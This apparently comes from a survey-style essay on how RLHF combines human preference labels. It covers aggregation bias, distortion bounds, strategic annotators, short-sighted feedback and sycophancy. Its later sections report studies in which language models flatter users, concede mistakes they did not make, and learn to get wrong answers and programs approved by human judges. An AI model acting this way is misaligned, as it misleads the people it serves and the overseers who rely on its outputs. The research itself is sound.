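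This result would surprise anyone who expects reward models to share the views of well-educated liberals, but the method may explain part of it. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will look closest to whichever group is most divided. Elle also compared the reward models with survey respondents rather than with the annotators who had trained them, so the pattern could come from the underlying language models. Higher general quality does not seem to guarantee less bias either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing five reward models that score between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, the standard test of such models, as well as a wider pool of 27 models.

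### Preferences that annotators cannot express

Even a representative pool of annotators can choose only among the answers the model produces. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, a religious annotator can only indicate which one is less unsatisfactory.

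The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants were given everyday requests and chose among answers that reflected different values. The researchers used these choices to place each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. They placed 21 language models on the same scales. Nearly all the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, where only 41% of the people fell.

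When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, as it might for an annotator, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional. Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The remedy is easy, but someone has to notice the problem first, and they can't tell what is missing from the labels on the narrower sets.

### Seventy people against thirty

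Suppose now that the pool matches the users exactly, everyone is honest and careful, and both answers are on offer. Combining the labels can still produce the wrong result. Let 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer answer B by 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority choose A 73.1% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A's share of the labels is

0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.00005 ≈ 51%

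The reward model therefore gives A the higher score. But the average gain from choosing A over B is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 10 = −2.3, so people would be 2.3 units better off with B on average.

Labels reflect the strength of a preference only through how consistently people choose, and consistency quickly approaches 100%. Someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it 99.3% of the time, so doubling the preference hardly changes the labels. In this example, average utility favours B once the strong minority exceeds 9% of the population, but the labels favour B only once it exceeds 32%. Between those two thresholds, the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order.

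This conclusion assumes that average utility is the right standard. Applying that standard requires comparing one person's 10 units of utility with another's 1, which can't be done from labels. Some people would defend the majority's choice on principle. Giving weight to strong feelings also rewards people who exaggerate them.

The same numbers can be used to distinguish bias caused by incentives from bias with other causes. Suppose 40% of users strongly prefer B. If the annotator pool matched the users, A would win only 44% of the labels and the reward model would correctly favour B. If a vendor's screening cuts the group that prefers B to 30% of the pool, A wins 51% of the labels, an error that better recruitment would fix. But if 30% is the group's true share of users, A still wins 51% in a representative pool, and neither higher pay nor perfect honesty would change the result.

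*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example that involves both causes of bias. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grants lose a great deal. The company samples its customers because their feedback is easy to get, but even with a representative sample of all applicants, it would not learn how much more the grants matter to some of them.

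### Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which answers people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it is fitted in the standard way to plenty of labels on randomly chosen pairs, with no information about who gave them. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates a point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

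Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A. Without C, A would rank first. A developer can thus change which of two answers the model learns to prefer by adding a third that hardly anyone wants.

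Nobody ranks B last, so it is not a bad outcome here. Borda count differs from majority rule and can help a minority as well as hurt one. It ranks answers in order of average utility when people's individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. It is most likely to get that order wrong when one answer divides people much more than another, as the grants do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

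### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means the method may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

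D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves this limit. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most D(s)², and for large s it can be at least about s, or twice the unavoidable minimum.

| s | How often someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
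|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The 70/30 example fits this scheme with s = 10. A is worth 0.1 to the majority and B is worth 1 to the minority, so the average value is 0.07 for A and 0.30 for B. Choosing A therefore gives people, on average, less than a quarter of the value they would have had from B.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a more extreme population. With s at 10, about 5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 95% get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's near-certain choice of the special answer offsets the majority's slight preference for the others, so the labels split evenly on every pair. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't distinguish it.

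Limiting drift can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in s, when annotators mostly compare answers with one that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model then learns how each answer fares against that rare answer, and poorly ranks the answers the model can use. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF performs this badly when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is close to what Lambert recommends. These worst-case results don't measure how much utility any existing chatbot loses.

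### Different answers for different people

One response is to preserve the disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer. They used data from Anthropic, which had asked annotators for the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, but they trained the models without labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging each answer by the low end of its spread cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, this method gives a small group of objectors something close to a veto.

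Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the 70/30 example, giving A to the people who prefer it and B to the others yields an average of 3.7 units, compared with 3.0 if everyone gets B and 0.7 if everyone gets A. The developer then needs enough labels from each group and has to know which group each user belongs to.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that lessens the first problem. The method learns one model that takes a user's groups into account, even when groups overlap, and in the long run it matches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. Adding more groups requires few extra comparisons, but reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 2% of users requires about 50 times as many comparisons in total as for the population as a whole.

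They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with Nash learning using a single policy for everyone, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Training on everyone's preferences together had raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training. It is uncertain whether this carries over to chatbots, because the researchers chose the groups after seeing some of the data, and four coffees are much simpler than a chatbot's possible answers.

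Demographic groups are also only a rough guide to people's values. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a reward model for women or for conservatives would still average over a lot of disagreement. *DVMap* (2026) trained a model to predict World Values Survey answers from detailed demographic profiles, and it was right 48.6% of the time on new profiles.

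Personalisation goes further and learns from each user. It avoids guessing a person's values from their age or income, but one person supplies few labels, and the developer has to store what it learns about them. It also suits matters of taste, such as which jokes a user likes, much better than matters of fact, since a model shouldn't confirm that Donald Trump won the 2020 election just because a user believes it. Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities, with experts providing evidence on accuracy, for example, and a representative sample deciding political disputes. This requires more computing, and someone still has to decide which quality takes priority when they conflict.

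### Protecting the worst-off group

If everyone must get the same model, a developer can make the worst-off group as well off as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes this approach. In the 70/30 example, it gives A 91% of the time and B 9% of the time, so both groups get 0.91 units on average, whereas always giving B would average 3.0 units per person. The majority has so little to gain from either answer that it counts as the worst-off group, and protecting it takes away most of the minority's benefit. The result also depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups.

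Sahoo and colleagues argue that such trade-offs are unavoidable. According to their "alignment trilemma", no form of RLHF can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, remain feasible to compute, and withstand manipulation or changed conditions. They argue that achieving high standards of representation and robustness for a global population would take a number of operations that grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. They add that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples but would need 10 million to 100 million.

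The trade-off is plausible, but these figures are not convincing. They come without data, and Zhang and colleagues' public dataset alone has 233,319 comparisons. The paper defines representation as estimating the population's average valuation of a model to within a small error. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random sample of 10,000 people does this to within 0.01 about 95% of the time, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The hard part is doing this for every context and every possible disturbance, because the computation required depends on d, which nobody has measured. At 50 dimensions, 2 to the power of d is about 10¹⁵, which a modern AI chip can handle in seconds. At 100 dimensions it is about 10³⁰, which is beyond any existing computer.

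Training a separate reward model to represent a small group can also make manipulation easier. Fifty dishonest annotators make up 0.5% of a pool of 10,000, but half of a group of 100 with its own reward model.

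## Annotators who misreport to steer the model

Some annotators may choose the answer they like less because they expect the false label to produce a model they like better. Economists call this strategic misreporting. A training method is strategyproof if each annotator does at least as well by telling the truth as by misreporting, whatever the other annotators report.

Strategic annotators misreport their preferences to make the model suit them. Careless annotators haven't worked out which answer is better, and honest dissenters truthfully report unusual preferences, such as liking curt replies when everyone else likes warm ones. Saboteurs want the model to get worse, so they only have to pick the worst answer. A strategic annotator's best lie depends on the aggregation rule, which is how the developer combines the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore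 describes annotators as strategic once they understand that rule.

Labels seldom show that an annotator is misreporting, because someone who pretends to hate jokes labels answers just as a person who hates jokes would. Dropping annotators who contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, wouldn't help. Annotators who misreport consistently would pass this filter and make up a larger share of the remaining pool.

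### Three raters and an average

Three raters score how formal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 1. Two want 0.4 and the third wants 0.6. If the developer averages honest scores, the result is 0.47. But if the third rater reports 1.0, the average is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.6, which is what that rater wanted.

The other two raters can retaliate by each reporting 0.1, which brings the average back down to 0.4. The third rater can't raise it again because 1.0 is already the maximum score. The developer is left with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, none of which matches any rater's opinion.

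If the developer instead takes the median, the middle score, the result is 0.4 from the start. The third rater can report 0.6, 1.0 or 0 and the median stays at 0.4, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* and note that the median is strategyproof if raters care only about bringing the result closer to their own view.

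Most annotators choose between two answers and can't enter a number such as 1.0, but they can still misreport. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, B wins on its Borda count although 60% of people like A best. If those people claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. Annotators can also exaggerate a preference by choosing the same answer more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time, so choosing it every time looks like a much stronger preference.

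### One annotator against ten

The most detailed analysis of this problem comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setting, k annotators each label n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen in advance. Every answer has d known features, such as warmth or length, and annotator i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of them:

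r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the answer's features and θ_i lists the annotator's weights. Honest annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their true weights, while strategic annotators choose as if they had other weights. Strategic annotators care only about how the finished model behaves, not about wages. The developer knows who gave each label and wants to maximise social welfare, here the average of the annotators' rewards, on the assumption that the annotators represent the population.

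Annotators can benefit from lying. In a small example, one annotator cares only about directness and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A has the higher total, 1.0 against 0.75, and each annotator gets 0.5. But the first annotator can label as if they disliked warmth as much as they like directness. A's apparent total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins, and the first annotator gets 0.75 while the second gets 0. Annotators can similarly exploit MaxMin-RLHF, the method that protects the worst-off group, by appearing worse off than they are.

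The damage can be far greater if annotators exaggerate a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a favourite football club, also with a weight of 1. The method accepts weights of up to 10. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B is useless but scores 0.01 on mentions of the club and 1 on semicolons.

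Honest labels give A a total of 9.9 and B a total of 0.01. Exaggerating the love of football to the maximum would raise B's total only to 0.1, so the eleventh annotator, the football fan, instead labels as if only semicolons mattered, with a weight of 10. This raises B's apparent total to 10, above A's 9.9. The fan gains 0.01, and the other ten lose all the value they would have got from A. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the fan's real interest in B smaller still to show that a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all the available welfare.

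This example depends on the developer estimating each annotator's weights separately and adding them up. Ordinary RLHF pools the labels instead. The ten honest annotators would choose A on this pair 73% of the time, so A would still get 66% of the labels even if the eleventh always chose B. Methods that model annotators separately can represent strong minority preferences better, but they also let each annotator change the result more by misreporting.

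### Why no method can guarantee both honesty and welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible social welfare. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that always pick a single winner and under which any of at least three candidates could win. If voters may rank the candidates in any order, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because the only lie is to vote for the candidate you like less. Once there is a third candidate, a voter whose favourite can't win may do better by voting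 for the less bad of the two leaders.

To apply the theorem, the researchers turn an election into an RLHF problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes an answer. Each answer has its own feature, so annotators can rank the answers in any order. An annotator gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. It must therefore either follow one annotator's preferences or ignore all but two of the answers, and either can lead to very poor results.

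A method that follows only one of ten annotators may pick answer A because that person likes it slightly more than B, even though the other nine like B best and get almost nothing from A. The total reward is then about 1, when B would have given almost 10. A method that considers only two answers may leave out a third that everyone wants, when everyone gets almost nothing from either of the two.

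Drawing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove the problem. Each of the ten annotators might have a different favourite that the others dislike, while all ten like the same compromise almost as much as their favourite. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite instead of the compromise, so it again delivers about a tenth of the possible total. Random methods may also choose between fixed pairs of answers some of the time, but with enough possible answers, the compromise is hardly ever in those pairs.

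These preferences are contrived, and the theorem doesn't predict how much welfare a strategyproof method would lose with real annotators. But it means developers must either accept some incentive to lie or find a setting in which such preferences and answers don't arise.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, assuming that each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer. Groups then do best to name their true favourite, although they may still lie about the rest of their ranking.

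### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method combines the two options. It works as follows.

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's labels, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labels leave plausible. This range shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each annotator and take the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a collection of plausible medians.
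4. Score each model the developer could train by the reward it earns under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The fourth step makes the method pessimistic, so that the developer doesn't rely on rewards that the labels barely support. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators give warmth weights of +2, +1 and −1, both the average and the median are positive, so either would reward warmth. The third annotator can make the average negative by claiming −10, but the median stays at +1.

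The median alone isn't enough to escape the impossibility result, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The combinations of levels that possible models can achieve then form a box, or hyperrectangle, in d dimensions. The best model has as much warmth as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Each feature is therefore decided by a separate vote between two options, in which annotators can't gain by misreporting. The elections in the impossibility proof violate the independence assumption, because a model that gives one answer more often must give the others less often.

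Real answers don't fit very well either, because a reply can't be both as detailed and as short as possible. An annotator who wants short answers might therefore gain by pretending to dislike detail.

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i's gain from lying is at most

c · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where c is a constant and κ_i is larger when the pairs shown to that annotator provide little information about some of the possible models. Annotators can't change κ_i, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels. Four times as many labels per annotator halve the possible gain. Some gain remains because the developer may misjudge the sign of a weak preference. Someone who slightly likes warmth can guard against this by claiming to love it, but this kind of exaggeration doesn't worsen the method's guarantee on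 social welfare.

According to that guarantee, the loss of average welfare compared with the best model is at most

c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the pairs cover the best model, for the annotator whose pairs cover it worst. The first term is the price of using the median instead of the average, and it falls as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it rises with the number of annotators. To go from 10 annotators to 100 without raising the second term, a developer would need about 100 times as many labels from each, or 1,000 times as many in total. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much lower.

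The first term falls only if the median weight approaches the average weight in a large group, a condition that the paper's first version does not state. This condition fails when opinions are lopsided, as in the 70/30 example. If the majority gives jokes a weight of +1 and the minority gives them −10, the average is negative but the median stays at +1, however many annotators the developer hires. The method then trains the model to joke as much as possible. Ignoring the strength of people's feelings stops them from exaggerating, but it also hurts the same minorities that ordinary RLHF can hurt.

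### Giving accurate annotators more weight

A developer can also deter lying by giving less weight to the future reports of annotators who lie. Some schemes use money as the deterrent, but Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust only these weights.

Their process runs in rounds, for example once a week. Annotators report how likely it is that answer A is preferable to answer B, and the developer trains the model on the weighted average of their reports. After releasing the model, the developer observes which answer customers preferred, scored as 1 for A and 0 for B. It then updates each annotator's weight:

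new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how quickly mistakes reduce influence. Squared error makes honesty the best policy for anyone who wants a high weight. An annotator who thinks A has a 70% chance of winning expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from reporting 0.7. Reporting 1.0 raises the expected error to 0.30.

A cruder weighting rule can reward lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which workers get a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%. Established methods have similar flaws. One family of methods infers the right answer from the workers' own reports, so workers can look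 reliable by copying the majority. Another method, Hedge, reduces weights exponentially with error, and workers with strong beliefs can gain by overstating them.

Hao and Duan also claimed in 2024 that the median is not truthful, which seems to contradict the example of the three raters. The two cases differ in what the raters want, and a rule that is strategyproof for raters with one goal may fail for raters with another. Conitzer and colleagues' raters want the result to be close to their opinion. Hao and Duan's raters want the status of having the system select their own report, so they converge on a common number, whether or not anyone believes it.

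The new scheme's guarantee is also weak over realistic periods. With N annotators and T rounds, its average squared error exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most 3√(ln N / 2T). For 100 annotators and a year of weekly rounds, this bound is 0.63, while a system that always answered 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 would take about 160 years. The scheme did much better in simulations with five workers of very different accuracy, where the best worker had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

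Both papers assume that annotators value weight for its own sake. An annotator who wants to steer the model might instead report honestly for months to build up weight, then lie in the round that matters most to them. Annotators also have no future weight to lose by lying in the final round.

### Accurate about what?

The 2024 scheme counts annotators as accurate if they agree with customers. This makes sense if all customers want the same thing. If 60% of them prefer A, an annotator who reports 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. One who honestly prefers B, and reports 0.1, has an expected squared error of 0.49. With 100 annotators and weekly updates, the second annotator ends the year with less than 2% of the first one's weight because of a minority preference.

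The mathematics obscures this problem because it depends on the assumption that annotators treat their own preference as the probability that customers will agree. Once annotators notice that customers differ from them, they can keep their weight only by predicting what customers will choose, so the scheme rewards good forecasters. That suits a developer who uses annotators as evidence about its customers, but it defeats the purpose if annotators are supposed to represent people who disagree with most customers.

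The 2026 paper avoids the problem by choosing questions whose answers can be physically measured. Drivers report whether a road is congested, and the platform later checks their reports against nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. Other workers report whether a radio channel is busy. Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data of this kind. The checks can be somewhat unreliable, since if they are wrong with probability ε, the report that serves a worker best differs from the truth by at most ε.

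But the paper acknowledges that generic crowdsourcing lacks such checks. No sensor can measure whether a condolence message should mention religion. Developers who can check answers, as with code, can often train on the results directly. Accuracy weights therefore help most when the check comes too late or costs too much to run on every answer.

### When a click cannot exaggerate

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF. Under its assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels gives each person the same welfare, on average, as a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each question and does what that annotator would choose.

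Now suppose that honest annotators always click on the answer they prefer, so that labels show the direction of a preference but not its intensity. If 100 annotators label equal shares of every kind of question, each one controls one percentage point of how often the model chooses A. An honest click moves the model one point toward the annotator's preferred answer, a lie moves it one point away, and no click can move it further. RLHF is then a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. The vote on each question is still strategyproof if some annotators label more of certain questions than others do.

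This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the honest annotators in their model give noisy labels. An annotator who prefers A by 1 unit and follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses A only 73% of the time, so they can give A more weight by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when labels are noisy, annotators always gain by exaggerating their preferences, and gain more the more they exaggerate.

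It would be harsh to call this lying, however, because an annotator who always picks the better answer is following the instructions. This counts as exaggeration only because, in the Bradley-Terry model, occasional picks of the worse answer indicate how weak the preference is. The gap between noisy RLHF and the strategyproof vote also shrinks exponentially as preferences become clearer, since annotators with strong preferences already pick their favourite almost every time and have little room to exaggerate.

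The result applies under three main conditions. People's utilities must be weighted sums of fixed features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting. The model must choose A about as often as the fitted reward gap predicts, which rules out the amplification that a small β produces. Finally, the questions in training must match those the model gets in use. Since annotators compare pairs, the model's task in use must also be choosing between two options.

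A chatbot doesn't meet the last condition, because it composes one answer out of countless possibilities. This is why A's supporters could gain by lying in the example with three answers. Misreporting their preference between B and C didn't hurt them, because the model never had to choose between those two alone. If it regularly did, the lie would sometimes make it choose C when they preferred B.

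The result fits much better with a system that decides which of two patients should receive a kidney. Kidney allocation is one of the four sets of human choices on which Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their framework. A random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four, but in the worst case its loss has no limit. In the 70/30 example, it gives A 70% of the time and averages 1.39 units per person, while always giving B averages 3.0.

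### Do annotators try to steer models?

The strategic annotators in these papers are constructed or simulated. As evidence of real behaviour, Hao and Duan cite studies in which many Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers to screening questions about, for instance, their demographics or devices, to get access to better-paid tasks. These studies show that people misreport for money, but not that they do so to change a model.

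The closest testimony comes from the contractor who admitted to Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answers to sabotage the models' training. The contractor also said they had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work. This is one anonymous person's account, and it describes sabotage and carelessness, with nothing to suggest an attempt to give the model particular views.

The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating similar material. The arithmetic supports this. If 80% of careful judges prefer A, and one of 300 annotators always votes against it, A's share of the labels falls from 80% to 79.7% and the inferred reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.37. The order would reverse only if more than 37% of the annotators always voted against A.

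Most paid annotators also have little reason to try anything subtler. They don't know how the developer combines labels, may never use the finished model, and could lose their job if a reviewer notices odd choices. Strategic misreporting would mean taking that risk for a tiny share of the influence over the model, whereas carelessness saves time on every task.

An annotator has more influence when few others work on the same kind of prompt, such as prompts in Welsh. The shift from preference labels to rubrics probably also makes steering easier, since a single expert may write the whole rubric for a prompt.

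Organised groups can also steer the model more easily, especially on close questions. If 5% of annotators always vote for B, they can overturn a majority for A whenever fewer than 52.6% of the other annotators prefer A. Political controversies and comparisons between rival products may often be that close. Researchers who study such attacks usually assume that someone has corrupted a fixed share of the labels and look for training methods that limit the damage.

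Users whose votes go directly into training are the most likely to misreport strategically. They use the resulting model, have no wages to lose, and may be able to open several accounts. A campaign also has more influence when few other users vote. If only 2% of ordinary users ever rate an answer, a campaign that gets 1% of all users to vote would supply about a third of the votes. A would then need support from more than 75% of the other voters to stay ahead.

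## Immediate approval and later benefit to the user

An honest and careful vote between two answers can still mislead the developer if it is cast before the user sees the outcome. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and none of them does. The chatbot drafts one answer that is correct and another that claims television A has it. The shopper can't see the specifications, so the false answer looks more helpful until the television arrives.

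### Expected and realised utility

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers in this position. They set a shopper's utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gives the maximum of 1.

After the frank answer, the shopper expects a utility of 0 and gets 0. Suppose that after the false answer, the shopper is 90% sure that A is suitable and believes it is the cheapest option. The shopper then expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 but gets −1. An annotator who imagines being the shopper forms the same expectations from the same text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 69% of the labels therefore favour the false answer, which leaves the shopper worse off.

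Write E(y) for the utility a reader expects after reading answer y, and U(y) for the utility that acting on it brings on average. Feedback is short-sighted when the labels depend on E although the user's benefit depends on U. For two answers,

E(A) − E(B) = [U(A) − U(B)] + [(E(A) − U(A)) − (E(B) − U(B))]

The first bracket is the difference in real benefit, and the second is the difference in how far each answer's apparent benefit exceeds its real benefit. For the false television answer against the frank one, the sum is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. A model can raise its score through either bracket, and the label does not show which. If the excess is the same for both answers, the second bracket is zero and the label still favours the better one.

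U has to be an average because good advice sometimes turns out badly, as when a shopper buys an excellent television on someone's advice and it breaks in a thunderstorm.

### A thumbs-up before the delivery

The annotator has moved on to the next task long before anyone learns whether the response helped the user, and the reviewer who approves the annotator's work doesn't know either.

Unlike the annotator, the user has a stake in judging the answer correctly, since they are spending their own money. But a user who clicks thumbs-up at the end of the chat is also guessing, because neither of them knows the resolution of television A, and paying them to concentrate harder wouldn't change that. When the wrong television arrives, the user complains to the shop and has little reason to find the old conversation and change their vote.

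### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also please people by telling them they are right. The best-known study of this, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), tested five now-outdated assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

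To find out whether people's preferences encouraged sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the pairs of answers in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Selecting answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common.

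Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. Let p be the probability that the starting model endorses a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the others. With the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training changes the probability of agreement by

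p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training raises agreement less in models that seldom agree with falsehoods to begin with, unless the score gap is large. If all agreeing answers score 0.2 more than all corrections and β is 0.1, a model that starts at 50% agreement ends at 88%, as in the earlier example of the flattering answer, but one that starts at 1% ends at only 7%. With a gap of 0.8, as in the television example, the model that starts at 1% ends at 97%.

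A developer who compares only average scores can also misjudge whether training will make a model agree with users more often. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is brilliantly written, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with β at 2 lowers that to 45%. Training with β at 0.5 raises it to 85%, because stronger training concentrates the model on the few answers with very high scores.

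In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused drift in every configuration. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

Current open models still give in to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions from five model families, at stages from the first round of training to release. Versions with only the first round showed little tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training had this tendency. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This fits the critics' account, but later training also includes imitating example answers, so preference labels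 may not be the cause. The newest commercial models may behave differently.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice on personal matters than people recruited online did. In a follow-up experiment, such advice reduced people's prosocial intentions. These measures are more useful than counting how often a model agrees, because agreement isn't always flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's methods in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and objected that researchers classify answers as sycophantic without evaluating how people perceive them.

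### More convincing, but not more correct

People can also approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

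| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

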